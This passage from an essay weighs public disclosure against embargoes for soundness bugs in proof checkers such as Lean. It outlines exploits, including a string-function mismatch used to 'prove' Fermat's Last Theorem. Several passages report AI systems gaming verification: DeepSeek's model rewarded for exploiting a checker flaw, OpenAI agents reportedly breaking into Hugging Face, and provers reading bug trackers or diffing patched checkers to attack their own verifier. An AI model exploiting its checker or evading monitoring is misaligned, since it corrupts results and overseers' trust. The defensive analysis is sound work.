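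All three bugs require a deliberately constructed input. Lean's developers said the bugs matter to people who check proofs from untrusted sources, but not to a project that only processes its own code. They still urged everyone on version 4.33.0 or earlier to upgrade.

### A second copy of the faulty test

Lean's developers first corrected the proposition test in change 14807. But inductive.h, the file that handles inductive types, contained its own copy of the old test, despite a comment there that the code should use the shared version. The developers corrected the copy in change 14843.

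In between, anyone who read the public fix could have run a text search of the rest of the kernel for the lines it replaced. Such a search takes very little knowledge of type theory, and an AI system could run one for every fix a project publishes. The developers have not said whether the leftover copy could have led to a proof of False on its own.

Users of stable releases got both corrections in 4.33.1. Anyone who built Lean from the repository between the two corrections would have had only a partial fix, and might reasonably have thought the problem was solved.

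### Had another kernel caught every bug?

In a March 2026 essay, Leonardo de Moura claimed that some independent kernel had caught every bug in Lean's official kernel. Taken literally, the claim might still hold after the August results, because Lean's developers believe that lean4lean does not have the proposition bug. However, Lean Kernel Arena does not count lean4lean as really independent.

The claim is also less reassuring than it sounds, because someone who followed the official advice and ran comparator with nanoda would have accepted a false theorem through the proposition bug. Running lean4lean instead would have stopped that attack, but not the Collatz disproof. Lean4lean also depends on Lean's runtime, so the overflowing counter probably affected it too. To catch both, the user would have had to run both checkers and reject any proof on which they disagreed.

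De Moura was describing bugs that people had already found, mostly without trying to fool several checkers at once, which Kumar would try in July. Tristan Stérin's search in March had also found flaws in both nanoda and lean4lean.

De Moura became less optimistic after the Collatz disproof. Brossard's advisory, hosted by Openwall (2026), quotes him as writing that this "is going to keep happening" because AIs are very good at exploiting soundness bugs in kernels.

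### The Lean Kernel Arena

The Lean Kernel Arena tests many checkers on the same exported proofs. Joachim Breitner started a thread about it on the Lean community's chat on 19 January 2026. Within an hour and a half, James Hanson, who had posted a fake proof of Fermat's Last Theorem two weeks earlier, pointed out that nanoda, one of the checkers, had failed one test by accepting a "theorem" whose statement was not a proposition.

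Lean Kernel Arena's test suite has valid proofs, invalid proofs and corner cases on which checkers may disagree. The Arena ranks checkers first by how few invalid proofs they accept, then by how few valid ones they reject, and breaks ties by speed on Mathlib. A checker may decline a test that uses a feature it lacks, and the Arena also treats a crash or a timeout as declining.

Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "always-reject"* shows why a test suite needs valid proofs as well as invalid ones. It describes a dummy program that rejects everything. On 1 March the program got all 42 invalid proofs right and all 94 valid ones wrong. By late November the suite had 97 invalid proofs. This increase is larger than the number of new soundness bugs, because some of the tests contain elementary errors, such as two definitions with the same name, and others mainly measure speed.

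Anyone can download the invalid proofs in an 8.4-megabyte archive, and the Arena asks for more because they help people who write new checkers. For example, a Python checker called rpylean accepted the cache exploit in earlier results but rejected it by late November. Developers can run every known attack on a new checker before anyone relies on it. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"* describes one such checker, written from scratch, that rejected 95 of the invalid proofs and declined the other two.

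The same archive gives attackers ready-made exploits for outdated software. Lean 4.28.0 accepts the Collatz exploit and both of the Arena's exploits for the cache bug.

In the Arena, the official kernel needs almost 34 minutes of processor time to recheck Mathlib, while a Rust checker called nano-lean does it in about 63 seconds and also rejects all the invalid proofs. Chris Bailey had doubted that a full replay was practical inside a training loop, but checkers this fast weaken that objection. They add less protection if they share code, though. The developer of Kiota, another checker, describes it as "not a nanoda fork", which suggests that some of the others are.

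The summary of kernel work in Lean 4.34.0, released on 14 September, lists the three OpenAI bugs again and no new soundness bugs. By late November the Arena was testing version 4.35.0, but it is unclear whether that release fixed any further soundness bugs.

### Trail of Bits and the marvelous proof

Researchers at the security company Trail of Bits found a different kind of flaw while using GPT-5.6 to test a new method of code review. In September they published a short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that exploited the flaw; Anthropic's genuine formal proof has 13 million lines.

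Lean can evaluate an expression by following its logical definition or by compiling it and running the machine code. The `native_decide` command runs the compiled code and adds the result to the proof as an axiom. Trusting that result is safe only if the compiled code always agrees with the definition.

The definition and the compiled code gave different results for a low-level function that extracts part of a string. When the function was called for a single byte at an extremely large position, the definition gave the empty string, because nothing is there, but the compiled code returned the whole original string. Trail of Bits used a string containing the words "a truly marvelous proof" and evaluated the same extraction both ways. This produced Lean proofs that the result was empty and that it wasn't, a contradiction from which Fermat's Last Theorem follows.

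The bug was not in the kernel, and the attack is easy to spot because `#print axioms` lists the axiom that `native_decide` added, along with Lean's three standard ones. Comparator would reject the proof unless the user had permitted that axiom. Trail of Bits called for more work on lean4lean and other alternative kernels, but a second kernel would not have helped much here because it cannot rerun the compiled code and can only accept or refuse the axiom.

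The developers responded quickly, but the repair took much longer to reach a stable release:

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 90 minutes after the report | A developer opened a fix for a memory fault in the function |
| About three hours after the report | The developers merged it |
| Five days after the report | Another contributor made the compiled code agree with the definition, which closed the issue |
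| 10 August | Lean released 4.34.0-rc1, a test version with the repair |
| 21 August | Lean released 4.33.1, a stable version without it |
| 14 September | Lean released 4.34.0, the first stable version with it |

Lean (2026) gives the date of the test version. If that version contained both fixes, Trail of Bits reported the flaw by about 5 August, and users of stable releases waited at least forty days for the repair. The company's article names the test version as the one with the patch, so the article probably appeared before 14 September. If so, the company published a working exploit before any stable version was safe from it, although the issue and both fixes had apparently been public for weeks.

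## Whether fast AI exploitation justifies an embargo

None of the proof assistant cases involved a confirmed embargo with an agreed publication date, so there is no direct evidence of how well one would have worked. The cases do give some idea of how long repairs took, whether attackers could have used the exploits in the meantime, and what harm people noticed.

### The cases compared

In this table, "none reported" means only that the published accounts mention no harm. The last row adds the 2025 sudo bug, a flaw in ordinary software whose embargo held until the agreed date.

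| Case | Channel | Finder | Time to fix | Exploit public before the fix? | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocq and propositional extensionality, 2013–14 | Mailing lists | Schepler, Dénès and Azevedo de Amorim | Almost ten months after Dénès mentioned a first patch | Yes | None reported |
| Isabelle's circular definition, 2014–16 | Web page and private messages, then a mailing list | Ondřej Kunčar | Over a year | Yes | Confusion in a security certification |
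| DeepSeek's missing theorems, 2025 | Lean's public chat | Lean users, after an AI model had used the flaw | Two and a half days for the variant that still worked | Yes | False benchmark results, probably false training rewards |
| Hanson's malformed number, January 2026 | Lean's public chat | James Hanson | Five and a half hours, in SafeVerify | Yes | None reported |
| Seven Rocq bugs, March 2026 | Public chat and GitHub | Tristan Stérin with AI agents | Probably 16 days at most, then a month until a stable release | Yes, for users of the stable release | None reported |
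| Lean's opaque values, July 2026 | GitHub issue | Patrick Hulin with GPT-5.6 Sol | Not published | Not known | None reported |
| False Collatz disproof, July 2026 | Public repository, then a GitHub issue | Ramana Kumar with an AI model | One hour after the issue, three days after the repository | Yes | None reported |
| OpenAI's three Lean bugs, August 2026 | Not published | Daniel Selsam with internal AI models | Not published | Not known | None reported |
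| Lean's string function, summer 2026 | Apparently a GitHub issue | Trail of Bits with GPT-5.6 | Five days, then at least 40 days from the report to a stable release | Yes, for users of stable releases | None reported |
| Sudo, 2025 | Private embargo | Rich Mirch | 90 days until publication | No | Attackers had used it by September |

The clearest harm came from DeepSeek's model, and no disclosure policy could have prevented it, because training had rewarded the model for exploiting the flaw before anyone reported it. In most of the other cases, no harm was reported, but this is weak evidence that none occurred, because people who cheat don't usually admit it and a laboratory might never notice that its training had rewarded some invalid proofs.

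There is also no documented case of an AI prover using a published kernel bug to prove a false statement within hours. OpenAI's agent came closest when it built two exploits from a bug that Selsam had already reported, but nobody has published how long that took.

Planning for such speed is still sensible. In the discussion of Hanson's exploit, Henrik Böving suspected that nobody had yet attacked Lean through specially crafted compiled files only because too few people in the community had the necessary skill and willingness. AI models make the skill much less scarce, and a bounty gives people a reason to use them.

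### An illustrative calculation

A simple calculation can show when secrecy would help. Users are exposed from the moment an attacker has a working exploit until those users run a repaired checker. The expected length of that period depends on six quantities. The one-hour fix time comes from the Collatz case, and the other five values are assumptions.

| Symbol | Meaning | Starting value |
|---|---|---|
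| e | Time an attacker needs to build an exploit after publication | 2 hours |
| f | Time the developers need to fix the bug | 1 hour |
| a | Patch gap after an open report | 14 days |
| D | Length of the embargo | 14 days |
| r | Rate at which others find the bug | 1/60 a day, or once in 60 days on average |
| a′ | Patch gap after an embargo | 14 days without private notice to operators, 1 day with it |

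The expected days of exposure are:

```
open report  = max(0, f + a − e)
embargo      = D − (1 − exp(−rD))/r + max(0, a′ − e)
```

Suppose that after an open report, developers take time f to fix the bug, users take a further time a to upgrade, and an attacker needs time e to start exploiting it. Users are then exposed for f + a − e.

Under an embargo, the developers have the fix ready on publication day, so the formula omits f. The last term covers the time between publication and the upgrade. The rest of the formula covers rediscovery and assumes that whoever finds the bug exploits it at once. If someone finds it on day 4 of a 14-day embargo, users are exposed for the remaining ten days. The chance that someone has found the bug by day t is 1 − exp(−rt), and adding this up over the embargo gives this part of the formula.

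With the starting values and no private notice, rediscovery adds about 1.5 days and the patch gap about 13.9, for a total of 15.4. Other values give very different results:

| Arrangement | Patch gap | Average time to rediscovery | Expected exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open report, slow upgrades | 14 days | Not relevant | 14.0 days |
| Open report, quick upgrades | 3 days | Not relevant | 3.0 days |
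| 14-day embargo without private notice | 14 days | 60 days | 15.4 days |
| 14-day embargo with private notice | 1 day | 60 days | 2.4 days |
| 14-day embargo with private notice | 1 day | 5 days | 10.2 days |
| 2-day embargo with private notice | 1 day | 5 days | 1.3 days |

### Why the patch gap and rediscovery matter most

Lean's developers fixed the Collatz bug in an hour. If users take two weeks to upgrade, even an instant fix would shorten their exposure by only that hour. The time to fix matters more when a repair takes months, as it did for Rocq and Isabelle in 2014, but an embargo that long would give other people months to find the same bug.

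The attacker's speed matters up to a point. If building an exploit took a month, everyone would have upgraded first and an open report would do no harm. If it takes two hours, users are exposed for almost the whole patch gap, and cutting that to two minutes would add less than two hours of exposure. Fast AI exploitation therefore makes open reporting riskier, but an embargo reduces the risk only if it gets users to upgrade sooner. Without private notice, users start upgrading on publication day as before, and rediscovery during the embargo adds to their exposure.

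With private notice, the 14-day embargo is better than an open report followed by a 14-day patch gap, unless others find the bug within about a day on average. If users would upgrade within three days of an open report, the embargo is better only if others take more than about 43 days on average to find the bug.

Nobody has measured the rediscovery rate for kernel bugs, and it probably varies a lot. Stérin's agents searched the Lean kernel in March and missed the Collatz bug, which was already there, but Kumar's model may have found the nanoda bug independently within weeks of Jeremy Chen. Because the rate is so uncertain, a short embargo is safer than a long one, and there is little reason to wait two weeks if the fix takes an hour.

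Assuming that every rediscoverer attacks overstates the exposure under an embargo, because many people who find a bug report it instead. If only one in five attacks, the embargo with private notice and rediscovery every five days gives 4.2 days of exposure rather than 10.2.

The calculation is also too pessimistic about open reports, because proof assistant users can protect themselves before they have a patch, in ways that sudo's users could not. After Hanson's post, an operator could have switched to comparator immediately. A bounty site could also stop accepting proofs until the fix arrives. If it does so within half a day of the report, its exposure is about 10 hours, which is shorter than under any of the embargoes in the table.

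An average also doesn't show that some people hardly ever upgrade. Developers were still running the small DeepSeek model with Lean 4.9.0 in August 2026, two years after that version came out. A two-week embargo would have made almost no difference to them.

### What rechecking can repair

The calculation gives every day of exposure the same weight, although the consequences may be very different. If a false theorem gets into a library, the maintainers can withdraw the theorem and recheck everything that depends on it. The Riemann Hypothesis shows how quickly they can do this, even for an enormous proof.

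Organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified Levent Alpöge's 17-million-line proof on 21 November 2026, a day after he released it. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people had by then compiled the code and produced the same export file. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, also ran independent checkers on the proof. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that Nanoda took about 28 minutes and con-leche just over three.

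The proof has held up since. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two shorter versions, of about 300,000 and 76,000 lines, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The University of Waterloo mathematician Rubinstein (2026) records in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that six kernels accepted the 76,000-line version the next day: Lean's default kernel, a stricter "paranoid" one, nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. His run took five hours. He had to do without comparator's sandbox, but Sutherland got the same result with it.

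Mathematicians do not yet have a complete proof that they can read. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, a working draft, reduces the Riemann Hypothesis to thirteen hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. Confidence in the result therefore depends almost entirely on the checkers.

If someone found a soundness bug in a proof checker, anyone with a proof's export file could rerun the repaired checker, probably within a day, and see whether it still accepted the proof. Serious doubt about a famous theorem would be embarrassing, but the mathematics built on it would not be lost. A few days of exposure are tolerable for this kind of harm, and an open report lets everyone start rechecking at once.

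### Harm that may be permanent

A bounty payment is harder to reverse, especially if a program has already sent cryptocurrency to an anonymous account. The Clay Mathematics Institute has a much slower process for its million-dollar Riemann Hypothesis prize. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the institute requires an eligible publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians before it considers an award.

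International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported in December that the institute had not decided whether to pay Alpöge. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, said that the rules came from "a pre-AI era". The rules may not suit AI-assisted work, but they protect well against soundness bugs. The two-year wait is far longer than any patch gap in the table, so the institute could recheck the proof with newer software before paying.

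Smaller prizes could use a shorter version of this. A marketplace might hold each payment for 30 days and then recheck the proof with the latest version of every checker. This would protect it from bugs fixed during the wait, however the finder reported them, but not from a bug that only the cheater knew about. Honest contributors would also have to wait for their money.

Software raises a more serious problem. If a faulty kernel accepts a proof that a program is safe, the program may contain the defect the proof was supposed to rule out. Brossard mentions DO-178C and ISO 26262, safety standards for aircraft software and road vehicles. An authority could suspend a certificate and order a recheck, but that would not undo an accident. Safety-critical projects usually check their own engineers' proofs, though, and triggering the recent Lean bugs required deliberately constructed input. The danger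 is greater if contractors or AI systems supply the proofs and nobody reads them.

The effects of false training rewards can also be difficult to reverse. A laboratory could retrain the model from a copy saved before the rewards went wrong, but it would have to know when the problem began, and it would lose the computing time spent since then. Other models may have learned from the faulty model's output.

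In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, Max and Thomas, the two practitioners who bet on whether an AI could fool Lean's experts, worry that a model trained to get past both Lean's kernel and a laboratory's monitoring could probably fool many people too. The DeepSeek case supports the first part of this argument, that training can reward fake proofs, but it provides no evidence that the model became better at deceiving people.

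### The case for staying open

Linux's developers treat any bug found with AI as already public, because they expect others to rediscover it. Reporting a proof checker's bug publicly also lets users rerun important proofs with another program while they wait for a fix.

Developers of other checkers also need the details to check whether their own programs have the same bug. Lean4lean shared the Collatz bug, and nanoda shared the proposition bug. A public fix also led Arthur Adjedj to point out a related case that Lean's developers had missed.

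Secrecy could also put maintainers in an awkward position, because people rely on their public assurances. If Lean's developers had known about an embargoed kernel bug on 21 November 2026, they could have privately rechecked Alpöge's proof with a repaired kernel and still honestly certified it. But the dozens of people trying to confirm the result for themselves would have been using software that the developers knew to be faulty. Once those people found out, some would probably have trusted the next certificate less.

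Open reporting works badly for operators who don't follow the discussion. Hanson named two people in his post whose services his exploit could affect, and one of them fixed SafeVerify that night, but few finders will know who needs a warning. An operator who learns of a bug from a CVE entry weeks later gains little from the original report being public.

### The case for an embargo

Brossard comes closest to arguing for secrecy in proof assistants. He called the soundness of their kernels "increasingly a matter of software integrity" and pointed out that Lean has no channel for private reports. But he didn't propose an embargo, and he published his own exploit when he believed no stable release contained the fix.

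Anthropic takes a stricter view of disclosure for ordinary software. When it described the vulnerabilities that Claude Mythos Preview had found, it said that over 99 per cent were still unpatched and that publishing their details would be irresponsible. The same reasoning applies to a kernel bug if attackers can use the details immediately and most users can do nothing until a patch arrives.

The argument for an embargo is strongest for a bug like the one behind the false Collatz disproof, which had a simple fix. After a private report, Lean's developers could have warned the main operators within a day or two, and few outsiders would likely have found the bug in that time.

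Whether fast AI exploitation justifies an embargo depends heavily on whom the developers warn. Anyone can download comparator, so Lean's developers cannot know everyone who uses it. If private notice reaches half of the users and the rest still take 14 days to upgrade, the expected exposure under a 14-day embargo rises from 2.4 days to 8.9, assuming rediscovery every 60 days on average.

Sending more notices also increases the chance of a leak. Someone who received a notice could submit a false proof to a marketplace that had not received one. The developers might therefore warn only operators whose losses would be hard to reverse. Automatic bounty sites and laboratories in the middle of a training run would take priority over a public leaderboard such as Lean's, whose operators can delete a false entry.

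Max and Thomas want soundness bugs to receive CVE numbers and projects to have enough money to assess reports and fix the bugs instead of dismissing them as uninteresting. Neither measure requires secrecy, but an embargo would also need people to answer reports, prepare releases privately and keep a list of operators. A small project without them might miss its own deadline.

### Intermediate arrangements

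Developers could announce that a fix is coming without saying what is wrong. Google's Project Zero does something similar when it names an affected product before publishing the technical details. Lean's developers could announce a kernel update for Thursday and advise bounty sites to hold payments until then. The announcement would reach operators whom the developers don't know. Attackers would also learn that there was a bug to find, so this would only make sense if the fix were at most a few days away.

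Another option is to publish the fix first and the exploit later. Linux's developers follow a version of this rule when they ask bug finders to keep the triggering method off the public list. The benefit depends on how much this slows attackers. If the time to exploit rises from two hours to two days, the calculated exposure falls from 14 days to 12 when users upgrade slowly, and from 3 days to 1 when they upgrade within three days. Delaying the exploit's publication therefore helps proportionally more when users upgrade quickly.

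An embargo may gain less time than that for a proof assistant, because the public fix shows an attacker where the old kernel was weak. The notes for Lean 4.33.1 explain exactly which test went wrong in the proposition bug and how a proof of False could follow. Lean's developers could write shorter descriptions, but reviewers and developers of other checkers would have less to work with. They would also have to keep the exploit out of public test suites for a while, even though another checker might have the same bug.

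Checking a proof with several checkers can reduce the danger whether reports are public or private. Suppose two checkers each have five published soundness bugs a year, and users take 14 days to install each fix. Users then run each checker with a known bug for about 70 days a year. If the dates are unrelated, these periods overlap for about 13 days a year, and an attacker would still have to exploit both bugs in one proof.

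The real benefit is smaller because checkers share mistakes, as nanoda and lean4lean each did with Lean's kernel. Checkers that work in different ways should share fewer. Joachim Breitner's lean-inductive-models translates Lean's inductive types into simpler forms, which a separate checker could then verify. According to the notes for Lean 4.34.0, it catches both exploits that OpenAI's agent built from the equality cache bug. The correctness proofs for con-leche and con-ron also help, although they still depend on how the rules are stated and on the software that checks the proofs.

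People already use several checkers for important results. In Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, Leonardo de Moura says that community members checked OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof with programs they had written themselves. That proof has hundreds of thousands of lines. Mathematicians still disagree about whether it answers the original question, and using more checkers can't settle that.

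Checking time is probably no longer a good reason to rely on one kernel. Five hours is a short wait before certifying a major theorem or paying a large bounty. It would be far too long for every attempt in a training run, but those attempts are much smaller, and con-leche can check all 17 million lines of the original Riemann proof in minutes. A laboratory could also use one fast checker during training and, before updating the model, run the others on every proof that earns a reward.

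### When the prover can read the tracker

An AI prover with internet access may read a bug report as soon as someone posts it. It could then exploit the bug in the checker that verifies its own proofs, without any outside attacker. This may have happened with Chen's report of the nanoda bug.

A laboratory can reduce this risk by cutting off the prover's internet access during training and evaluation, so that the prover cannot look up new public reports. A report may still enter a later model's training data, so the laboratory should update its checkers before training that model. Otherwise the model may be able to exploit a reported bug that the outdated checkers still contain. A two-week embargo would only slightly delay the report's entry into the training data.

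Isolation can also fail. Max cites the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as a reason to expect agents to misbehave under the pressure of training rewards. A laboratory that relies on isolation would still be wise to install checker updates quickly.

Public bounty sites have less control because they cannot stop a contestant's model from reading GitHub. They have the most to gain from private notice, since a few hours' warning would let them suspend payments or upgrade before the report appears. But a prover that makes thousands of attempts against the same checker may also find the bug by itself. Kumar's model, for example, produced the Lean half of his exploit before anyone had published it. Keeping the tracker private would help against such a prover only for bugs that the prover could not easily find without a hint.

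Private notice creates another problem at AI laboratories, because a laboratory's own agents may be able to read the warning if an engineer copies it into an internal chat or shared repository. Maintainers could send the laboratory an updated checker without describing the bug, but an agent with access to both versions could look for the bug by comparing them. Whoever installs the update would therefore have to keep the notice and the new code away from the agents until every checker that judges their work runs the repaired version.
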